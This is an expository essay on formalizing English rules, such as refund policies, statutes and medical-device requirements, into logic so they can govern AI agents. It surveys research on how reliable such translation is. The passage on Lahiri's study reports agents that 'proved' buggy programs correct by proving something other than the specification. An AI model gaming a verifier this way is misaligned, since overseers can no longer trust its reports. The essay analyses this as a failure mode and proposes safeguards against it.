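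$$\text{Heap}(1{,}000{,}000)$$

$$\forall n > 1\,\big(\text{Heap}(n) \rightarrow \text{Heap}(n-1)\big)$$

Applying the second formula 999,999 times gives Heap(1), so a single grain is a heap. Every step is valid. In classical logic, anyone who rejects the second formula has to accept that for some number $n$, $n$ grains make a heap and $n-1$ do not.

Mahtani lists three popular responses:

- **The epistemic theory** accepts the sharp boundary and adds that nobody can find out where it is.
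- **Supervaluationism** looks at every acceptable way of making "heap" precise, and counts a sentence as true only if it is true on all of them. "There is a smallest heap" is then true, although no particular number of grains is the smallest heap.
- **The degree theory** allows truth values between 0 and 1. If each grain lowers the degree by a millionth, each step of the argument is true to degree 0.999999, but the small losses add up.

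The philosopher Rory Collins rejects both the theory of precise boundaries and supervaluationism. He argues that supervaluationism fails to deal with higher-order vagueness, since the line between clear heaps and borderline ones is vague too. He thinks fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, may solve the paradox.

Whichever theory is right, the shop still has to pick a number. A program can't use a boundary that nobody can know. Under supervaluationism, the shop could pay automatically after 14 days, refuse before 7 and pass the rest to an employee, but it has to choose the 7 and the 14. Under the degree theory, a parcel that is ten days late might be "very late" to degree 0.6, and the shop has to choose both the scale and the degree at which it pays.

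### Cases that nobody foresaw

Defining "late" with a precise number removes its vagueness, but some gaps in a word's meaning appear only when the world changes. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this open texture in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

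Waismann imagines a cat in the next room that someone sees, strokes and hears purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Using the word "cat" has never required us to decide whether such an animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

A more realistic example is "mother". People once assumed that the woman who provides the egg, the woman who gives birth and, adoption aside, the woman who raises the child are the same person. Reproductive medicine separated the first two roles, so a program that used to need one formula now has to choose among three:

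$$\text{providedEgg}(x,y) \qquad \text{gaveBirth}(x,y) \qquad \text{raises}(x,y)$$

Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the next gap will appear. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) points out that he claimed this for most empirical concepts, not all. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that he did not clearly separate what a word means from what anyone can know.

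A more common objection concerns words for natural kinds, such as "gold". Waismann imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would say that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, so science can settle whether the metal is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but they note that people classify things for many purposes besides science. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges. The objection also has little relevance to words like "manager", "refund" and "vehicle", because the things they describe have no hidden nature for science to discover.

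The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made "vehicle" the standard example in 1958, with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He argued that a legal rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Lon Fuller replied that words alone never settle even the core. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for. The two men would write different formulas:

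$$\text{vehicle}(x) \land \text{inPark}(x) \rightarrow \text{forbidden}(x)$$

$$\text{vehicle}(x) \land \text{inPark}(x) \land \text{defeatsPurpose}(x) \rightarrow \text{forbidden}(x)$$

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller's other example is better. A railway station bans sleeping to keep homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a delayed train. It is arguable whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is certainly asleep, so the rule clearly applies even though the result is bad.

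Schauer also defends Hart by pointing out that Fuller's truck is a striking example only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the ban. So the words of the rule carry meaning apart from its purpose, and a formula can capture much of that meaning.

The second formula doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide what defeats the purpose. An engineer can instead list the known vehicles and have the program return "undecided" for anything unfamiliar. This works if the program can recognise unfamiliar cases. If it treats everything missing from the list as permitted, it will allow an unlisted delivery robot into the park without flagging the case.

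### Exceptions in the British Nationality Act

Lawyers often deal with awkward cases by adding exceptions. This causes trouble in classical logic, where a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Suppose "goods returned within 30 days qualify for a refund" is a formula about all goods, and another rule excludes goods made to order. Learning that a returned item was made to order then produces a contradiction instead of cancelling the refund. Default rules let a program keep a conclusion until new facts override it, which logicians call nonmonotonic reasoning.

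*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an attempt to translate the 1981 statute that defines British citizenship into logical rules. In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into an extended form of Prolog without help from a lawyer. The group estimated that the complete program would have about 500 rules. A demonstration with about 150 rules prompted the user for the facts of a case and could explain its conclusion rule by rule.

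Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if the father or mother is a citizen or settled there. This translates almost word for word into an if-then rule. For exceptions, the program used negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true whenever every attempt to prove Q fails. For example, one section grants citizenship to certain people unless a later subsection excludes them. If the program can't prove that the exclusion applies, it concludes that the person is a citizen.

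The rule for abandoned babies was harder. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The condition therefore contains two negations, "not (the child was not born to a qualifying parent)", and the result depends on how the program reads each of them:

| Reading of the two negations | Condition for citizenship | Baby with unknown parents |
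|---|---|---|
| Both classical, so they cancel out | Someone proves that a parent qualified | No citizenship |
| Both as failure to prove | The program can prove that a parent qualified | No citizenship |
| Outer one as failure, inner one classical | Nobody proves that neither parent qualified | Citizen |

Only the last reading fits the purpose of the law. Prolog couldn't express it directly, so Sergot and colleagues had the program ask the user about the parents' status only when both parents were known. The translation also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are later found and neither qualified, the baby's citizenship should lapse, but the drafters did not provide for this.

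Negation as failure treats whatever the program can't prove as false. This is reasonable if the rules and records are complete, but Sergot and colleagues warn that in law it is notoriously hard to know whether one has found every relevant provision. Default rules can also conflict. Suppose a shop refunds faulty goods and does not refund sale goods, and a customer returns a faulty toaster from the sale. In Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980), these rules produce two sets of conclusions, each internally consistent, one with a refund and one without. An engineer can rank the rules, but the ranking is a policy decision. The principle that the more specific rule wins doesn't help here, because neither rule is more specific.

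### Where judgement returns

The Act also requires "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. Sergot and colleagues did not try to define them either. Their program could answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, which leaves the judgement to the user. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes this as bracketing the vague concepts. Another provision lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years "in the special circumstances of a particular case". The group wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides it should.

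Some phrases required interpretation before anyone could write a rule. One condition covers people who would have become citizens "but for" having died. Taken literally, it depends on what would have happened if they had not died. Sergot and colleagues assumed that the drafters only wanted to avoid repeating a long list of conditions, so they wrote the list out as extra rules. They found it harder to work out what the drafters had intended than to write the logic.

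The group also had to revise its rules repeatedly. It began with a simple relation, "x is a parent of y". But under a later section, a man counts as the father of only his legitimate children, and under another, children can become legitimate when their parents marry. The group therefore had to add a date to the relation and change every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues compare their rules to mathematical axioms, from which theorems follow rigorously but which no rigorous procedure can justify.

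The experiment is good evidence that a program can represent the structure of a statute. The group found less ambiguity than expected, and most conditions depended on concrete facts such as dates and places of birth. But the Act was a favourable case because it was fairly self-contained and courts had not yet interpreted it, which is partly why Sergot and colleagues chose it. They also tested the program on only a limited number of people, some of them invented.

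### What Jones ought to do

The citizenship rules define a status, so they don't need a symbol for "ought". Many other rules state obligations, which people can break. Deontic logic represents obligations with an operator O, where O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case. In the standard system, O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning one where things go as they should.

Roderick Chisholm found a problem with this in 1963. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, give his four sentences with their most literal formulas, in which $g$ means that Jones goes to help his neighbours and $t$ means that he tells them he is coming:

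| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones ought to go. | $O g$ |
| 2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. | $O(g \rightarrow t)$ |
| 3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. | $\lnot g \rightarrow O \lnot t$ |
| 4. He does not go. | $\lnot g$ |

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Yet the formulas lead to a contradiction:

1. In every ideal world Jones goes, and in every ideal world he tells them if he goes. So he tells them in every ideal world, which gives $O t$.
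2. The third and fourth formulas together give $O \lnot t$.
3. The standard system rules out $O t \land O \lnot t$, because some ideal world exists and Jones can't both tell and not tell the neighbours in it.

The contradiction can be avoided by changing either of two formulas, but each change makes redundant a sentence that seemed to add information. If sentence 2 becomes $g \rightarrow O t$, it follows from sentence 4, since a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. If sentence 3 becomes $O(\lnot g \rightarrow \lnot t)$, it follows from sentence 1.

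A common remedy is an operator with two places. $O(t/g)$ means that in the best worlds where Jones goes, he tells the neighbours. $O(\lnot t/\lnot g)$ means that in the best worlds where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them. These formulas are consistent, but in the usual version of this logic, it doesn't follow from $O(\lnot t/\lnot g)$ and $\lnot g$ that Jones, who has stayed at home, ought not to tell them.

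Allowing the inference also causes a problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* explains. "If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently" sounds acceptable. But if Doe is going to kill her, the inference gives him an obligation to kill her gently, even though he could still choose not to kill her. One compromise allows the inference only once the violation is unavoidable. *On Chisholm's paradox* expresses a similar idea, that people's obligations depend on the best world they can still reach, not on a perfect one.

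Taking time into account works well for a promise that someone breaks on Friday and apologises for on Saturday, but less well for a housing estate that ought to have no dogs, ought to have no warning signs if it has no dogs, and ought to have warning signs if it has dogs. The same puzzle arises there, even though nobody acts and there is no sequence of events.

Other logicians distinguish an ideal "ought" from an actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two such meanings, and that it is unclear which should guide action. Saint Croix and Thomason argue that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several separate problems.

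A payment governor mostly avoids these problems because it only has to decide whether a request is permitted. McNamara and Prakken observe that few computer programs for law use deontic logic, perhaps because so many legal concepts are definitions. The problems return when a company writes rules for what should happen after a violation. Suppose an agent must never pay an unapproved refund, but must report any that it does pay. An engineer might write "paid without approval → reported". This formula is true both of an agent that never made such a payment and of one that made fifty and reported them all, so the company needs a separate record that the payments were wrong.

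### The box in the pen

Winograd's councillors showed that grammar and a dictionary are not enough to interpret some sentences. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, had already made this point with a short story. Little John was looking for his toy box, and finally he found it. "The box was in the pen." If "pen" has only two meanings, the last sentence has two readings:

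$$\text{in}(\text{box}, \text{playpen}) \qquad\qquad \text{in}(\text{box}, \text{writingPen})$$

In Bar-Hillel's example "The box was in the pen," where the box is a toy box, readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make this choice. He said a program would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he considered the idea of giving it one absurd. He argued that people know infinitely many facts because they can infer new ones at once. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

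Today's LLMs easily recognize when "pen" means a playpen, which Bar-Hillel thought programs could not do. He was right that this requires knowledge about the world, which even Cyc's staff never finished writing down. LLMs learn it from text instead, and they choose an interpretation probabilistically. If a governor relies on an LLM to interpret a sentence, the logic is applied only after that probabilistic choice.

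Speakers also rely on shared assumptions. A customer who writes "can you do the same for the other one?" may want the same amount back on a second order, or a refund to the same card. Formal semantics treats context as an input, so words like "I" and "today" have exact meanings once the speaker and date are known. For other language that depends on context, a theory needs the set of things that speakers take for granted. Shapiro and Roberts point out that this set also includes assumptions about what the other person takes for granted, and so on. Bar-Hillel (1971), in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, complained that even the best linguistic theories did not deal adequately with pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation. Later theories represent shared assumptions precisely, but a refund agent can't use them to work out which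 assumptions this customer is making, so it often has to ask.

### Exact meaning or established use

These problems reflect an old dispute about whether natural language has an exact meaning that a formula could capture. Montague thought there was no important theoretical difference between English and the artificial languages of logicians. The best argument for his side is that people understand sentences they have never heard before. Schauer, an American lawyer, knew nothing about corporate insolvency and much more about freedom of expression, yet he could make more sense of a New Zealand statute on the first than of a French provision on the second. Much of his understanding of the statute must have come from general rules of English.

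In his later philosophy, Wittgenstein held that a word's meaning is, in most cases, its use in the language. He pointed out that board games, ball games and card games need not share any one feature that makes them all games. People learn the word "game" from examples and extend it by resemblance, without a definition. Fuller went further and tied meaning to the particular occasion on which a word is used. Schauer thinks this misreads Wittgenstein, because "use" refers to the habits of a community. In baseball, for example, umpires in the American and National Leagues once applied different strike zones under the same rule book. An umpire could not switch to the other league's version at will, so the same text had two fairly stable meanings.

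A linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past might translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". W.V. Quine argued that the linguist could adjust the rest of the translation so that either choice fits everything the speakers ever say or do. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

For writing rules, these positions conflict less than they seem to. Montague's method combines dictionary entries but doesn't determine which things the entry for "vehicle" covers. Wittgenstein's doubts mainly concern such entries, and the rules for combining them can still be exact. Quine's rival translations should not worry a company much, because they fit the same behaviour. A company's more ordinary problem is that its past decisions fit many rules that disagree about future cases.

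Wittgenstein's own early work inspired a proposal at the other extreme. In the *Tractatus*, published in 1921, he held that a sentence has meaning only if it pictures a possible state of affairs. A post on an AI safety forum suggests turning this into a filter for LLMs. Every name would have a sort, such as person or payment, and every predicate $F$ would have a list of the sorts it accepts, $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$. A statement passes only if the sorts match:

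$$F(a_1, \ldots, a_n) \text{ is well formed} \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{sort}(a_i) = \sigma_i \text{ for every } i$$

If "approves" requires a person as its subject and a refund as its object, the filter blocks "the refund approves the manager". The post's own example of nonsense is "The Absolute prefers symmetry". The filter would run before any check of truth, and the post presents it as potentially the fastest and least computationally demanding safeguard.

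This kind of check is useful in a small formal language, where compilers already do it. The post acknowledges that checking all of English requires a complete catalogue of sorts for every name and predicate, everyday and technical. Cyc gives some idea of how much work that is, and because of open texture the catalogue would never stay complete. People also constantly break such rules and still make sense, as in "head office approved the refund". The most serious problem is that dangerous sentences can be well formed. "We have paid your $80" passes whether or not anyone paid, and so does an instruction to email a secret file to an attacker. The post is therefore wrong to claim that sentences which pass the filter cannot conceal goals.

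### Choosing a narrower meaning

A company can avoid much of this trouble by stipulating its own definitions instead of trying to capture ordinary English. For its refund policy, it can define a parcel as "very late" if it arrives more than 14 days after the promised date, and a refund as "approved" if a manager has confirmed it from their own account. These definitions don't have to match what most people mean by the words, as long as they are clear and suit the company's purpose.

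Lawyers and logicians have long done the same. Shapiro and Roberts mention statutes that replace the loose word "home" with the defined term "domicile". Schauer notes that terms like "bailment" have a plain meaning for lawyers, though hardly anyone else uses them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, interest in the vagueness of ordinary language grew only after philosophers gave up the ideal-language doctrine, which had placed vagueness outside the scope of logic.

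The governor can enforce the stipulated rule exactly. This is a strong argument against the claim that problems of meaning make a logic governor impossible, but the exactness has several drawbacks for the company.

Some decisions will be worse than a sensible employee's. A customer gets no refund for a wedding dress that arrives 13 days late, after the wedding, but does get one for a spare phone charger that arrives 15 days late. The company can add an exception for goods needed by a certain date, but each exception requires more definitions and more facts. People can also exploit an exact cutoff, for instance by splitting one $80 refund into two of $40.

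Customers will still read the words in their ordinary sense. If the agent writes "your parcel is not very late", this is true under the policy but will sound absurd to someone who has waited 13 days. "Speech" and "contract" cause similar confusion in law because they have both a legal and an everyday meaning. An invented term would avoid the confusion, but the company would have to explain it.

Stipulating a definition also moves some of the uncertainty into the words of the definition. For example, it is unclear whether a parcel "arrives" when a courier leaves it with a neighbour who is on holiday. Shapiro and Roberts similarly argue that technical definitions in general are precise enough for the purpose at hand but may still have open texture. Someone at the company has to notice the new cases and update the rule.

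A company can set the meaning of a term only where it has the authority to do so. It can define "very late" in a voluntary promise to its customers. But if the law requires it to repair faulty goods within a "reasonable time", a court can find that 30 days was too long, even if the company programmed its agent to use that limit.

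## How accurately rules can be translated into logic

A company that has defined "approved" and "very late" must still translate its rules into formulas. Experts used to do this by hand, as Sadri did with the British Nationality Act. LLMs now do it far faster, but the formulas are only useful if they match the text.

### The four steps of a translation

Most current systems work in roughly the same way:

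1. **Fix the vocabulary.** An engineer or an LLM lists the variables that the formulas may use, each with a type and a description. For the refund rule, these are *amount*, a number of dollars, and *approved*, which is true or false.
2. **Write the formulas.** An LLM receives the text and the vocabulary and writes a formula for each rule.
3. **Repair the syntax.** A parser or solver rejects any formula with a missing bracket or an unknown variable, and the LLM tries again with the error message.
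4. **Test the meaning.** Software, an LLM or a person looks for cases in which the formula and the text lead to different decisions.

The vocabulary deserves more attention than it usually gets, because all later steps depend on it. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who shares an album through a web app and lets band members download the tracks. One vocabulary gives each user a role, such as "band member", so a member of any band could download the album. Another records which band made the album and who belongs to that band. If the engineer chooses the first vocabulary, no later check can detect the mistake, because every formula and test uses the same variables.

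### No correct formula to compare with

A formula $F$ is a correct translation if it gives the right decision $D$ in every possible case $c$:

$$\forall c:\; F(c) = D(c)$$

A solver can check this completely if $D$ is also a formula. It searches for a case in which the two formulas differ. For "amount > 50" and "amount ≥ 50", it would find a refund of exactly $50. If it proves that no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent, even if they look different.

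In practice, $D$ exists only as an English sentence and in the mind of the person who wrote it. A solver can't search either of these, and there is no correct formula to compare against, since anyone who had one wouldn't need a translation. A wrong formula can therefore pass every formal check.

Researchers can measure how often this happens by using test sets that come with reference formulas. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, did this for linear temporal logic, which has operators for time, such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". In this logic, "every approved refund is eventually paid" becomes the first of these formulas:

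$$G\,(\text{approved} \rightarrow F\,\text{paid}) \qquad\qquad (G\,\text{approved}) \rightarrow F\,\text{paid}$$

The second formula differs only in its brackets, but it requires a payment only if the refund is approved at every moment. Both formulas are well formed, and neither is contradictory or trivially true, so a formal check would accept both.

NeuroNL2LTL is a small language model trained on about 180,000 pairs of requirements and formulas from 13 fields, including aviation and medical devices. On new requirements, 86.2% of its outputs were well formed, free of contradictions and not trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. More than half of all outputs therefore passed every formal check but were wrong by this measure. The checks caught 28.4% of the errors. In a sample of 100 missed errors, the most common kind was misplaced scope, as in the example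 above, with 41 cases. Another 28 confused similar operators, such as two versions of "until".

The 27.8% result is weak evidence about current models. NeuroNL2LTL has only three billion parameters, and the commercial models in the comparison date from 2024. (The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4%.) Each requirement also had only one reference formula, so a defensible alternative reading counted as an error. The finding that the formal checks were ineffective is more likely to hold for stronger models, because a better translator doesn't help a contradiction test detect a wrong threshold.

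A stronger model can make matters worse if it knows which result the user hopes for. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) had AI agents translate short Python programs into a formal language and prove that they met their specifications. Half of the 206 programs contained a known bug. A single agent doing the whole job "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. A sound verifier had accepted these proofs, so the proofs for the buggy programs must have been about something other than the original program and specification. Lahiri then divided the work into stages and did not let the translating agent know what it was supposed to prove. With a current frontier model, this version gave a verdict on 128 programs and was right on 92% of them. Likewise, a company should not ask the same LLM both to write a formula and to get a particular answer approved by that formula.

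### VERIMED and the dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, built a system called VERIMED that tests a translation in several ways without a reference formula. They tried it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. One requirement, for example, is an alarm if the machine infuses more than 400 millilitres during a bolus, an extra dose of fluid:

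$$(\text{bolusActive} \land \text{volume} > 400) \rightarrow \text{alarmActive}$$

The vocabulary had 85 variables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated all 64 requirements in one go, and the solver accepted the syntax on the first attempt.

VERIMED then uses the solver to check whether all the requirements can hold together, whether the condition in each one can ever occur, whether each one can be broken, and whether any of them follows from the others. The first three checks found nothing, and the last found two redundant requirements. One of these makes the machine divert the dialysis fluid away from the patient's filter if the fluid's conductivity, a measure of its salt content, leaves the permitted range. Another requirement is that the conductivity must be between 12.5 and 16 millisiemens per centimetre. Written as a formula, this made it impossible for the conductivity to leave the range,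 so the diversion rule was redundant because its condition could never occur.

The formulas stated something that ought to be true as if it were always true. The operator O in deontic logic expresses this distinction. In a real machine the conductivity can go wrong, and deleting the "redundant" rule could harm a patient. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look at the requirements, not as proof that a rule can be deleted.

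VERIMED finds ambiguous requirements by having the model translate each one five times, with sampling switched on, and having the solver compare every pair of formulas. For 12 of the 64 requirements, at least two formulas differed, and these 12 averaged about four different formulas in five attempts. Most of the differences that Hall and Eiers describe concern the ends of a range. If the fluid's temperature should be between 33 °C and 40 °C, one formula may allow both endpoints, another neither, and a third only 40 °C. The solver returns 33 °C and 40 °C as the values where the formulas differ. Two other requirements set thresholds for detecting air in the blood at flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200.

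The LLM then uses these cases to rewrite the requirement more precisely, for instance by adding that both endpoints are allowed. Within five rounds, all five translations agreed for each of the 12 requirements. The rewritten text is clear, but the LLM may have chosen a meaning the manufacturer didn't intend, so VERIMED shows the new wording to a person for review.

Hall and Eiers also planted faults by writing 256 altered requirements based on real accident reports, with changes such as a wrong value, a missing condition or an alarm that no longer goes off. In 249 cases (97.3%), the solver found a difference between the altered requirement and the original formula, so the formulas are detailed enough to reflect nearly all such changes. The test doesn't measure what share of the mistakes in a new document VERIMED would find, because a new document has no original to compare against.

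In a second test with 64 handwritten faults, the solver distinguished 63 of them from the original requirements. None of the 64 contradicted the other requirements, so a company that checked only for contradictions would have missed them all. For example, one fault required the machine to do the opposite of disconnecting the patient and sounding an alarm when the fluid was too cold, and the specification was still consistent.

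The last experiment tested whether the finished formulas can correct an LLM's answers. Each of 65 questions described a state of the machine and asked what the machine must do. If the solver rejected an answer, the LLM could try again up to five times, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
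| The requirements that the answer broke | 80.0% |
| The broken requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The first attempts were about equally good in all four conditions, so the difference comes from the feedback. A counterexample evidently helps a model more than a list of broken rules, because it gives the exact state of the machine in which the answer fails. But "accepted" only means that the answer follows from the formulas. If a formula contained the wrong temperature limit, the same feedback would steer the LLM towards a wrong answer.

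### When all five translations agree

VERIMED's five samples come from the same model, and they can all share a misreading. Suppose a requirement has two plausible meanings and the model chooses the more common one 95% of the time. The chance that five independent samples all have this meaning is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The check would therefore miss this ambiguity about three quarters of the time. With a preference of 99%, it would miss it 95% of the time. Taking 60 samples would reveal the 95% preference almost every time, but no number of samples would reveal an ambiguity if the model always translates the sentence the same way. In that case, if the author meant the other reading, all the formulas would be wrong even though they agree.

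Disagreement between translations is good evidence that something is unclear, but agreement mostly shows that the model reads the text the same way each time. In Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, for example, requiring three translations to agree only slightly reduced the share of approvals that were wrong. Using different models should help more, but only to the extent that they misread different sentences.

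Hall and Eiers acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a formula matches the intended meaning. VERIMED also can't represent time properly. For example, it turns a requirement that the blood pump stops and remains stopped into a formula about only the machine's current state. Five samples could agree on that formula even though it doesn't require the pump to remain stopped.

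### Translating there and back

Another way to test a formula without a reference is to translate it back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a method that starts with an LLM turning a rule into a formula. A separate LLM call, without access to the original rule, turns the formula back into English, and a third call turns that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, an LLM goes through the three translations in order and repairs only the first one that changed the meaning.

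This check has a blind spot. Suppose the first translation of "refunds above $50 require approval" is wrong and the other two are right:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original rule | Refunds above $50 require approval. |
| First formula | amount ≥ 50 → approved |
| Back into English | Refunds of $50 or more require approval. |
| Second formula | amount ≥ 50 → approved |

The two formulas are equivalent, so the check passes. Any error in the first translation will pass if the model then translates the wrong formula faithfully. A better model is more likely to do so, although it also makes fewer errors in the first translation. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore call agreement "necessary but not sufficient". "Necessary" is slightly too strong, since a correct first formula can fail the check because of a mistake in a later translation.

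The method can still work as a warning, because a sentence that is hard to translate is likely to cause trouble in more than one step. Amrollahi and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 rules from the Texas traffic code and 77 from the state's hunting and fishing law. A separate, much smaller language model estimated how far the English version of the first formula had drifted from the original rule. The rules that still failed the solver's check after repairs had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much estimated drift as those that passed. No correct formulas were available to confirm these estimates.

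Repairing a single step worked better than starting again if the LLM found the right step. Claude found it reliably, but GPT-5.2 did not. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, targeted repair was again the most successful method.

VERIMED also includes a round-trip check, which all 64 dialysis requirements passed. One of them was the rule that made a wrong conductivity impossible, so the check did not detect the most dangerous problem in the set. In a second test, on 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain medication, 135 passed on the first attempt and the other nine passed after one round of repairs.

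In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often the round-trip check misses errors. They took correct formulas for simple English sentences, planted one error in each, such as a reversed implication or a missing negation, and ran a version of the check with small language models. On sentences from the ProofWriter collection, the check accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the wrong ones. On the PrOntoQA collection, it rejected 16.0% of the wrong ones. The models had presumably translated most of the planted errors faithfully in both directions. Comparing the reconstructed English with the original sentence would catch more of these errors, and a company's own staff can do this without learning any logic.

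### Turning instructions into policy code

These methods are well suited to the policies that govern an agent's actions, because companies already have the rules in English and AWS's policy language Cedar comes with tools for analysing the resulting formulas. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, June 2026) presents a system that translates an agent's instructions, its list of tools and the company's policy documents into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. Ordinary software then checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and a second LLM checks whether they match the text. Both return any problems they report to Gemini 3 Pro.

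Mondl and colleagues automatically translated the medical-records policy that Hong and colleagues had written for MedAgentBench. Mondl's group counts 88 rules in the policy, and Hong's group had programmed checks for 23 of them by hand. The automatic translation covered more. As evidence, Mondl's group replayed recorded runs of the agent and reports that the translated policy would have blocked a higher share of them than the hand-programmed checks.

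The results could also mean that the policy is too strict. In one set of 300 ordinary runs, which already had the handwritten checks, the agent tried to change a medical record in 86, and the Cedar policy blocked 85 of these. Many of the tasks required such changes, so a hospital's agent might be able to do hardly any of that work under this policy. Some of the blocks may be justified, since one of the rules that applied most often requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes a record. But a mistranslated rule that blocked every change would have scored just as well, and the experiment did not compare the formulas with correct ones or measure how many tasks the agent could still complete. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off policies that are too strict.

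AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues developed, provides better evidence because they compared its policies with correct ones. Its main idea is to settle what the policy should do before anyone writes the policy. An LLM splits the requirements into small conditions, each linked to one sentence, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another LLM, approves them one by one. Software combines the approved conditions into a floor, the set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the set of requests that it may allow at most. An LLM then writes the policy, and a solver checks that

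$$\text{floor} \subseteq \text{policy} \subseteq \text{ceiling}$$

If the policy allows too much or too little, the LLM receives a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. It is not allowed to change the floor or the ceiling.

To get correct policies for comparison, Vatsa and colleagues started from the formal side. They assembled 200 structured specifications, compiled each into a Cedar policy with ordinary software, and only then had an LLM describe it in English. A translation counted as correct if it permitted exactly the same requests as the compiled policy. They also collected 316 requests based on three existing requirements documents, such as one for a university's course registration, and worked out the right decision for each. In both tests, AutoCedar and direct translation used the same model, GPT-6-Luna:

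| | Direct translation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the correct one, out of 200 | 132 | 178 |
| Requests that the vocabulary could express, out of 316 | 253 | 270 |
| Requests decided correctly, out of 316 | 109 | 268 |

The direct translation did worst on a hospital system. The categories in its vocabulary were so broad that it could express 189 of 208 requests but decided only 51 correctly. The band members example showed the same problem on a smaller scale.

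AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 policies, and the solver proved that each of these satisfied its floor and ceiling. Yet 19 of them, almost 10%, were wrong because the floor or ceiling was itself wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floor required the policy to allow a request that it should have denied, which is usually the more dangerous kind of mistake. The experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes a human reviewer would have noticed. Real documents are likely to cause more errors, because the 200 English descriptions came from complete specifications and were unusually explicit.

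### A grammar as an independent check

All these methods rely on an LLM, directly or indirectly, to determine what the English text means. FOL-Proof, which Clark and Katz published in November 2026, instead uses the hand-written English Resource Grammar. The grammar produces the possible parses of a sentence, and fixed rules turn each parse into one or more formulas, each representing a possible reading. A solver then compares these with the LLM's formula. FOL-Proof accepts the LLM's formula if it is equivalent to any reading, and rejects it only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and none matches. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

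Clark and Katz paired 2,000 fairly long sentences with logical formulas, half of them correct and half containing one error. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. The best of three small LLMs, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 74.4%, because it accepted nearly all the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. Clark and Katz did not test much larger models, which would surely do better.

FOL-Proof did make mistakes on formulas that LLMs had written themselves. In 3,000 translations of the long sentences, it accepted ten that differed from the reference. Five of these came from sentences like "some refund is not approved". The grammar allows two formulas for such a sentence:

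$$\exists x\,(\text{refund}(x) \land \lnot\,\text{approved}(x)) \qquad\qquad \lnot\,\exists x\,(\text{refund}(x) \land \text{approved}(x))$$

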